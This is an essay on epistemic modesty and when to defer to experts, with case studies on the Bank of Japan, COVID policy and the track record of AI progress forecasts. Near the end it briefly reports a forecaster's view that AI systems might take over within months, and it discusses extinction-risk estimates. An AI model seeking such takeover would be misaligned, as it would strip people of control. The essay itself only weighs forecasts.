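Epistemic modesty is the policy of giving your own opinion no more weight than any equally able person's. Lewis defends a strong form of it, in which your belief should follow the balance of opinion among people who know at least as much as you do, however convincing you find the arguments on one side.

He asks you to imagine Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and disagree about whether one is an oak. They have heard all of each other's reasons, and Adam's credence is still 0.8 while Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so his credence should be 0.6. If they argued about 10,000 trees, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always siding with Adam. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as likely to be right as he is, so he should move to 0.6 too.

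If Adam stopped at 0.7 because the shape of the leaves looks convincing to him, he would be doing what Lewis calls double counting, since the leaves are why he said 0.8 in the first place. He would also give his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's, although he has agreed that she is just as good a judge.

Lewis admits that simple averaging isn't always correct, and borrows an example with two coins. You see that one landed heads, a friend sees that the other did, and each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Once you hear each other's estimates, you should both be certain that both are heads, since anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. You still end up agreeing, as the symmetry between you requires, but at 100% rather than the 50% average, because each of you knew something the other didn't.

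Lewis compares your brain to a sundial and the brain of someone who knows much more than you do to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing to what you know about the time. He applies this to someone who studies macroeconomics for a few months and then confidently joins one of its opposing camps. An outsider would hardly change their mind about economics on hearing that one more partly trained person had picked a side, and you shouldn't give that person's choice more weight when the person is you.

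People often justify rejecting an expert view by saying that the experts are biased or have a poor record. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Economists' bad forecasts are no reason to trust yourself unless you forecast better. If politics distorts their opinions, it may distort yours as well. Experts may still be more reliable than you even if they have a bias you don't. A drug company that wants favourable results, for example, will get them more easily if its drug works. And if you did show that professional philosophers were hopeless on some question, thoughtful people outside universities might still have studied it for longer than you.

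This is a hard test to pass, and it should be. But the comparison with clocks assumes that experts are much more reliable than the person who disagrees with them. On long-range political questions, where Tetlock's specialists did barely better than chance, they may be only slightly more reliable.

### Yudkowsky's case for judging institutions

Yudkowsky is as modest as Lewis about share prices, because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. If you think Microsoft's shares are mispriced, you are probably wrong. He compares the apparent error to a $20 bill that has been lying for hours on the floor of a busy station, which somebody would have picked up if it were real.

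The Bank of Japan is different, because a single committee sets its policy. An investor who thinks the policy is bad can't overrule the committee, and can't profit from that view if share prices already reflect the damage. The committee's members don't earn bonuses when the economy grows. An expensive mistake could last for years because nobody would be rewarded for fixing it. Yudkowsky says it would be no great surprise if such a body were competent, or if it were incompetent, so you have to look at the arguments.

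He doesn't expect people to work out the answers alone, either. Choosing between experts who already disagree takes much less skill than contributing to their field, just as picking the likely winner of a race is easier than winning it. He estimates that someone who puts in years of work might improve on the world's knowledge of a subject once or twice in a lifetime, and that most people never will, though they can often pick a side in a dispute between experts.

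Yudkowsky also argues that nobody can consistently follow a rule of never trusting their own judgement. He once questioned someone who thought we should treat every brain as equally good at finding the truth. Most people believe in God, so Yudkowsky asked why this person didn't, and the answer was "Just no." But anyone who overrules the majority on that question has trusted their own reasoning about when to defer. You could defer to leading scientists instead, most of whom don't believe in God, but then a believer could just as well defer to priests.

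Yudkowsky also thinks modest people ignore much of what they know about themselves. People are asleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If "I think I'm awake" were your only evidence, you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. You are much surer because you have other evidence, which dreamers lack. Similarly, someone who has practised forecasting and kept score can count that in her favour, even though many bad forecasters also believe they are good.

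Lewis accepts much of this. He agrees that you need some judgement of your own to decide who the experts are, and he uses his when he gives the existence of God a probability of about 0.1, partly because most believers didn't reach their belief independently. He also describes a case where the answer depends on which experts you choose. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it could be built. Lewis suggests checking whether people in one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether someone with access to both, such as a government, had chosen between them.

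People still disagree about how often an outsider can tell that experts have failed. Lewis thinks that even the people most admired for bold dissent are right more often than chance but wrong more often than right. *Book review*, a 2017 post on the blog Bayesian Investor about Yudkowsky's book, takes a position between Lewis's and Yudkowsky's. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to dismiss comparisons with past cases when a situation seems new, since Tetlock advises forecasters to look for comparisons even then. The book didn't persuade him that modesty is generally harmful, but he thought it helped identify areas where it is harmful.

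### Whether modesty defeats itself

Most philosophers who have written about disagreement reject anything as strong as Lewis's view. So a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Lewis concedes that this counts against his position and offers defences that he calls incomplete.

Lewis's rule of deferring to experts would tell him to abandon the rule if most experts rejected it. He replies that his critics may only be claiming a right to keep their opinions, not that people who keep them are more accurate. He also points out that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. Even a milder rule, such as giving other people's opinions some weight, has this problem. You can avoid it by ignoring other people's opinions entirely, but then you would learn nothing from seeing all your neighbours' bins out on Tuesday when you thought the collection was on Thursday.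 So Lewis defers on everything except how much to defer, and admits that this is inelegant.

Elga proposed a similar exemption for his own view. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, doubts that anyone who takes modesty seriously can accept the exemption. If philosophers are unreliable about other controversial questions, they are probably unreliable about modesty too.

Christensen thinks modesty doesn't need the exemption. He imagines a philosophy student, Modini, who lowers her credence in the solution to a famous puzzle from 95% to 75% after learning how many experts reject it. Older students then persuade her that rational people ignore such evidence and trust their own minds, so she now believes her 75% is probably irrational. Christensen argues that she can still reasonably keep it. She lowered her credence because people often go wrong on such questions, which remains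 true whatever she now thinks "rational" means. Similarly, a pilot short of oxygen should doubt her arithmetic even if she has no theory of rationality. This seems a better answer than Lewis's, although it supports modesty in general and not his particular version.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, which he had written was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know better than the bank's economists, but he was relying on other economists, above all the blogger Scott Sumner. Less than a month later, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank set out to double the money supply and raise inflation to 2%. Yudkowsky reported in his book that Japan's real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling and then grew by 2.3%. He took this to confirm that the old policy had cost the country trillions of dollars.

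Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. There was no sustained inflation until 2022. Prices jumped briefly in 2014, almost certainly because of a rise in sales tax. The Bank of Japan kept postponing the date by which it expected to reach its inflation target. In 2018 it stopped giving a date, and MNI, a financial news service, described Japan as only halfway to the target.

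The Bank of Japan published a review of its monetary easing in December 2024. *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (investingLive, 2024) reports that the bank estimated the programme had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, but had not been effective enough to make people expect 2% inflation. According to The Japan Times (2024), a study by the bank's staff put the average effect on inflation at no more than 0.7 percentage points. Japan's yearly output in this period was roughly $5 trillion, so the extra output over eleven years would come to between $0.7 trillion and $1 trillion.

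The Bank of Japan was judging itself, and The Japan Times noted that its studies generally favour its past decisions. Economists quoted in Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) thought the bank had paid too little attention to side effects. But the bank also admitted failures. In a speech, *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, Kuroda's successor Ueda (2024) says the programme helped end deflation in the mid-2010s, along with government spending and stronger economies abroad. He says inflation then stayed below 2% partly because more women and older people took jobs, which held wages down, and partly because firms and customers had got used to prices that didn't rise.

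Inflation eventually passed the target, and AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, put it at 3.0% in December 2024. But Ueda says a surge in import prices after the start of the pandemic set off the rise, so this was not a good test of what printing money can do. Real growth was about zero in the 2023 fiscal year and 0.5% in 2024, according to MURC (2026), a Japanese research firm.

Yudkowsky's defenders have two reasonable replies. Sumner thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive but was still convinced the policy had helped. He pointed out that Japan's working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, so even steady growth was an improvement. Other readers said the bank had never created enough inflation to test the theory properly. That may be true, but then Yudkowsky should not have presented the theory as confirmed.

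Yudkowsky did better in an imaginary dialogue he wrote with a central banker, which Econlib called "quite prophetic". The banker trusts her own experts, who expect 2% inflation, while Yudkowsky trusts bond traders, who expect less and turned out to be right. This is closer to Lewis's advice than it sounds, because Yudkowsky was in effect deferring to a larger and better-motivated group of experts than the banker's.

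On the evidence so far, he was probably right that the Bank of Japan had been too cautious before 2013, but he was wrong about growth before the change and probably exaggerated what the caution had cost. Nobel laureates and earlier Japanese governments had made similar criticisms, so someone following Lewis would have seen that the experts were divided and might have leaned towards the critics without being very confident. That person would have been less likely to claim that trillions of dollars were at stake.

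### Masks and delayed second doses

In *Deference for Bayesians*, Halstead (2021) gives a different reason why experts can be wrong as a group. He thinks many of them look mainly at published studies of the exact question and neglect theory, common sense and evidence from related subjects. He calls this "myopic empiricism", a phrase he takes from Bryan Caplan.

Halstead's first example is the advice against masks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A review in April 2020 covered 31 studies of masks and other barriers against respiratory illness, 12 of them randomised trials. It found small reductions in infection that could have been due to chance, and concluded that the evidence wasn't strong enough to support widespread use of masks. Halstead replies that everyone agreed the virus travelled in droplets from the nose and mouth, so people should have expected a barrier to help, and a handful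 of inconclusive studies shouldn't have changed their minds. He says later research proved him right.

One reader objected in the comments that health authorities had never simply said that masks don't work. The World Health Organization had told infected people to wear them but had not recommended them for healthy people, and headline writers shortened this to "masks don't work". The authorities also wanted to save scarce masks for medical staff. Another reader still found it odd for officials to say that masks protected doctors and stopped patients from infecting others, but that nobody knew whether they protected someone wearing one in a shop.

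This second reader has a point, and the distinction between healthy and infected people was less useful than it seemed, because people without symptoms could spread the virus. But telling a whole population to wear masks may achieve much less than masks' ability to block droplets suggests, because many people wear them badly or not at all. Researchers went on disputing the size of the policy's effect long after Halstead wrote. Common sense was a good guide to whether masks block droplets, but a poorer one to how much a mask policy would help.

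His vaccine example is stronger. In January 2021, Britain decided to delay second doses for up to 12 weeks, instead of the 21 days that had been tested, so that as many people as possible could get a first dose. The British Medical Association and the World Health Organization opposed this because no trial had shown that protection would last. Halstead argued that, given what is known about other vaccines and the immune system, it would be very surprising if protection collapsed within a few weeks. By the time he wrote, evidence had shown that the immune response held up.

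Britain's vaccine advisers had recommended the delay, so people who supported it were choosing between groups of experts rather than rejecting them all, which Lewis could accept. The outsider needed to notice that opponents were mostly objecting that no trial had tested the delay, not predicting that it would fail.

Halstead advises deferring to experts on what the published studies show, then treating the studies as one piece of evidence among several. This is risky because people can be far too sure of their theories. In the comments he gives a 98% probability that a minimum wage reduces the demand for workers. He supposes that a study has a 30% chance of finding no effect if there is one, and a 70% chance if there isn't. One study that finds no effect would then lower his credence only to 95.5%. By the same calculation, five such studies, if independent, would lower it to 41%, and someone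 who started at 80% would drop to 63% after the first.

Whether Halstead should ignore such a study therefore depends on whether he was justified in being 98% confident. One reader thought no amateur could be. Lewis uses the same example, the minimum wage, to argue for modesty. Every economist knows the textbook argument that a minimum wage destroys jobs, yet 38 leading American economists were fairly evenly divided about it in a poll. Lewis thinks these economists probably know something else that beginners don't.

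Another reader cited the philosopher Michael Strevens, who argues that science has succeeded because scientists insist on settling arguments by observation, even when this seems unreasonable. Without that rule, people with a theory they like can explain away any result. Pauling also had a plausible theory about vitamin C. Halstead replied that nobody can do without theory, because even applying an American study of masks to an English city means assuming that masks work the same way in both places. He is right, but he accepts that he has no general rule for when theory should win, and his list includes only cases where he thinks it did.

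### What can justify dissent

Suppose that when most experts in a field agree on something, they are wrong 5% of the time. You study one such question and find an objection that seems decisive. Suppose you would find one in 80% of the cases where the experts are wrong, and also in 20% of the cases where they are right, because you sometimes misunderstand the subject. Your objection then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance that the experts are wrong from 5% to about 17%, so your objection would be mistaken in about five out of six such cases.

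These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why an argument that convinces you usually isn't enough to justify rejecting the experts' view. You also need evidence that would be rare if the experts were right.

Evidence the experts haven't considered can justify holding a view most of them reject. Lewis warns that most people who think they have such evidence are wrong. The experts may know about it and think it too weak to mention, it may already be in the literature, or it may not bear on the question. He suggests trying to predict what the experts would believe if you showed it to them, and then allowing for your fondness for your own idea.

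An incentive that biases the experts' answer can also justify dissent, provided you can say which way it biases them and why it doesn't affect you. If the experts would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, their opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves you with whatever the other evidence supports and doesn't make the opposite view likely. For example, the Bank of Japan's governors would not have earned a bonus for a better policy. This explained how a mistake could last, but Yudkowsky still needed an economic argument to show that there was one.

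It is also easy to suspect bad incentives everywhere. Attacks on string theory had made Yudkowsky doubt modern physics. After experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find it. Physicists found it in the remaining 10%. To his credit, he made a bet that could prove him wrong, reported the result and trusted physicists more afterwards.

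Another good reason is a better record than the experts' on the same kind of question. This has to be a record of disagreements, since anyone can be right by agreeing with experts. Suppose you have dissented ten times and been right three times, in a field that is usually right 95% of the time. That would be a remarkable result, and people should take your next objection seriously. But you should still expect to be wrong about it. Lewis gives successful dissenters the same advice. They should look into their idea further, and bet on the consensus in the meantime. (Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI are a separate record.)

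The best sign that experts are wrong is that they change their minds when they see the argument. In the example above, suppose experts would accept a good objection half the time and a bad one 2% of the time. If they accept yours, the chance that they had been wrong rises from 17% to 84%. If they reject it, the chance falls to about 10%. When OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, Fortnow accepted the result within days, although almost everyone in his field had believed the hypothesis.

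Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to test this using a bet. A dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's case. If the expert becomes significantly more favourable, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the dissenter pays. Many dissenters would instead say that experts are too closed-minded to be worth asking. Sometimes they are, but nearly every crank has an explanation for why experts won't listen, so having one doesn't distinguish a dissenter from a crank.

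You may need much less confidence to try an idea than to believe it. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, which an ordinary light box hadn't relieved. He spent about $600 on bulbs and put up 130 of them at home, although he could find no study of the idea. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter. One case can't show that the treatment works, and he said he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. But when the cost is $600 and the illness is severe, even a 10% chance of success is a good reason to try. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to stop an effective treatment, or to a central bank whose mistakes affect millions of people.

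### Why a field needs dissenters

If everyone deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion most people reject may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. He thought even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer objections forget why they believe what they do.

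Lewis accepts that modest people could free-ride on those who investigate. His solution is to separate your own impression from your all-things-considered view. You can develop a minority theory, collect evidence for it and argue for it in public while believing that it is probably wrong. The work is worth doing because a group of people who each follow an unlikely lead has a good chance of finding something.

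Suppose 100 researchers are looking for a cure, and there is a 90% chance that the popular approach is the right one and a 10% chance that an unpopular one is. Each person working on the right approach has a 5% chance of finding the cure, independently of the others. If all 100 take the popular approach, the field has an 89% chance of success. If 29 of them switch to the unpopular one, the chance rises to 95%, the highest any split can give. Switching helps because, if the popular approach is right, 71 people are almost as likely as 100 to find the cure. Yet each of the 29 should still think there is a 90% chance that their approach is wrong.

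Sumner, the economist whose blog persuaded Yudkowsky, says he plays the part of a "worker ant", who looks for the truth independently and nudges his profession towards it. But he thinks that if he became dictator, he should carry out the policy that economists in general consider best, not the one he prefers, because from the outside there is no reason to favour his view over Paul Krugman's. Yudkowsky seems to have been more confident in Sumner's criticisms than Sumner thinks an outsider should be.

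Perhaps few people can spend years on an idea they expect to fail. Lewis suspects that researchers who make great discoveries often have to be overconfident, and suggests that fields should tolerate this overconfidence but not admire it. Others can specialise in weighing their ideas. An outsider should therefore not give much weight to the fact that an able researcher has devoted her career to an unpopular theory, because a well-run field would have a few people doing that whether or not the theory was true.

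## How well experts have predicted AI

Twenty years ago, few people believed that AI would soon outdo humans at difficult work, and nobody could test the idea. Since then, AI researchers, forecasters and company bosses have made many predictions about what AI would do by specific dates, and enough of these have been settled to measure their accuracy.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* about its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the first three surveys. In those surveys, AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do every job that well.

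| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. Then ChatGPT came out, and the date moved by 13 years in a single year. Large news can justify a large revision, but the forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. Jobs consist of tasks, so the dates for all tasks and all jobs should nearly match, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart.

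The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. On the question about tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The change of wording moved the date further than the year that included ChatGPT's release did. I take "2047" to mean little more than "probably this century".

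It is too early to check that date, but one other forecast from the 2024 survey can be checked. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. An OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Klainerman thinks the model solved a much weaker version than the one that matters, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

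Someone who gave the solution a 50% chance of arriving by 2054, and assumed the same chance each year until it arrived, would have given it about a 4% chance of arriving by September 2026. This could have been an unlikely event, but it is more likely that the researchers were too pessimistic, since other groups made the same mistake about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a common concern about such surveys, that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to answer. If that happened here, the rest of the profession was even further off.

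### The tournament of 2022

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by 2025, but they differed on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
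| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, you could multiply these ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four results came from better language models, so the evidence probably favours the experts by something closer to 3 to 1. The experts still forecast one of these outcomes poorly, giving it a probability of only 8.6%.

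The experts did no better overall than the superforecasters because specialists on climate technology overestimated progress. The median expert forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2022, a listener had no easy way of knowing which specialists to believe.

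Individual forecasters from both groups were also less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored the formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

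### The expert panel since 2025

The Institute now also regularly surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which most people call LEAP.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same numbers. OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes about a year after the survey.

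Many forecasters who gave low figures started from the past rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anybody would solve another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, almost exactly the panel's answer. Starting from past rates is usually good practice, but it misled people here because only humans had been working on the problems during that time. Those who gave high figures pointed to AI's Olympiad medals and to a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the seven. Forecasters who gave low figures mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk.

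Several panellists gave low figures mainly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. So the 10% may understate how capable they thought AI was. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a forecast of 38% in November 2025. That forecast was higher partly because the question didn't require a solution by 2027.

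Panellists also cited FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems run by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it, and several people took the low score as a reason for doubt. By September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Todd, who was on the panel himself, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath as a whole by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to read the scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. These scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

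In spring 2026, the panel was still underestimating the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

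Panellists' views have changed only slightly since 2025. Experts who answered both times raised their average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. Superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will match very good professionals at nearly all desk work before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects this in about 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

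Strictly speaking, that question asks when most of the panel will agree that such AI exists, and the answers are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented answers to another question of this kind, about which scenario of AI progress would come true, as if they were ordinary probabilities. The Institute corrected it after readers noticed.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

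People who already believed in rapid progress did better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
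| FrontierMath problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks done (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The experts were close on mathematics and a little too optimistic about software. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

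Todd compared the groups over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. He thinks you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, gives famous optimists a worse record. It counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But it collects the most attention-grabbing claims and counts predictions that came true late as misses.

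These comparisons provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical results all depend largely on how fast AI improves. AI happened to speed up in this period, so anyone inclined to predict fast progress would have looked skilful. In a slower year, the optimists might have had no advantage. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

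### The forecast that came back

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. By then, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had slipped to 2029, and Lifland's to the early 2030s.

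In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they abandoned those dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI caused some 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them had given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

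The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a model that could be proved wrong, and for saying when it was. An outsider should still be careful about their new date. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so a dramatic revision rests largely on one uncertain estimate. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that faster AI research doesn't show whether the resulting systems will surpass experts in fields where data is hard to collect. People who expect that obstacle to slow progress have no reason to change their minds because of METR's report. His argument seems right, and it weakens the group's forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, to which they give between 35% and 65%, more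 than it weakens their forecast about automated research.

### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022, Yudkowsky was telling people that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky too readily, and reviewed his past forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's opinion deserved no more weight than that of any other capable person who had spent a long time on the subject, though he didn't dispute that the risk was serious.

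His clearest examples are Yudkowsky's oldest predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and thought people would then almost certainly use it to destroy humanity. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also began designing a programming language for this AI, and said it would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

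In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a few programmers in a basement who have a deep insight and write an AI that improves its own code. He thought it plausible that the world's output would then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and data.

Garfinkel had two further complaints, which depend more on judgement. He thought the arguments for AI risk in the early 2010s had large gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% at the time. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on "coherence arguments", in which theorems about rational choice are used to predict how advanced AI will behave.

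He called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also estimated a chance of around 50% that he would later want to correct something in the post. After a long discussion, he added links to his reflections on what the post had got right and wrong, and to a clarification by the AI researcher Rohin Shah of the point about coherence arguments.

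In Yudkowsky's defense, he was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answered that 20 isn't that young, and that the old belief closely resembled the current one because both were confident, unusual predictions that a new technology would soon kill everybody. He added that Yudkowsky had discussed his early neglect of AI risk but, as far as Garfinkel knew, had never publicly addressed these particular failed predictions.

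These examples show a tendency to err towards sudden and drastic change, though a list of failures can't give a failure rate. His claims about the Bank of Japan went wrong in a similar way, because they were more accurate about direction than size.

Events since 2022 have supported both sides. AI companies have spent enormous sums on computing power, and their systems have improved by steps that outsiders could follow, which counts heavily against the basement scenario. But Yudkowsky did well on one checkable forecast. In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that began in late 2021, he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave it 8%. AI reached that level in time, which favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1, and over the tournament's superforecasters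 by about 7 to 1.

Christiano has since moved closer to Yudkowsky on speed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. If something like that happens, Yudkowsky will have been more right about the suddenness than Garfinkel allowed, though still wrong about the small team. For now, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his warnings about speed seriously, but not to adopt his near-certainty about the outcome, which no settled forecast has tested.

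### A sceptic's record

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is perhaps the best-known critic of claims about AI. The title of his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* now looks wrong, but it is too vague to score. Two of his other calls are easier to judge. In 2024, Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against Musk's prediction about AI and the smartest human, and Musk's date passed without it coming true. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, forecast the kind of leap in mathematics that AI has now made. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

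Marcus was right once and wrong once, but the wrong call is stronger evidence about his judgment. Most bold predictions with short deadlines fail, so someone who rejected all of them would also have been right about Musk's. A better test is whether Marcus also accepts surprising claims that turn out to be true, and on mathematics he didn't. However, I chose these calls much as Garfinkel chose his, and two calls are far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy.

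How a forecaster responds to a miss can be more informative than a handful of results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks this was probably true at the time but says it no longer is, since AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest that August. When a sceptic revises his view like this, readers can learn that the evidence has changed.

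### Accuracy and the fear of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's more accurate forecasters were about as worried about several dangers by 2100, including AI, as the less accurate ones. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions, and the correlations between accuracy and the groups' estimates of these dangers were all close to zero. An outsider could simply follow the people who forecast AI well if they also agreed about extinction, but this comparison found no such pattern.

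With only 38 questions, luck played a large part in who landed in the top group, and most of the questions weren't about AI, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Epoch's survey doesn't settle the question either. Its respondents forecast benchmarks well, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at everything would lead to something as bad as extinction. But they were recruited mostly from followers of an AI newsletter, so the group includes few people who are both well informed and unworried.

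The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

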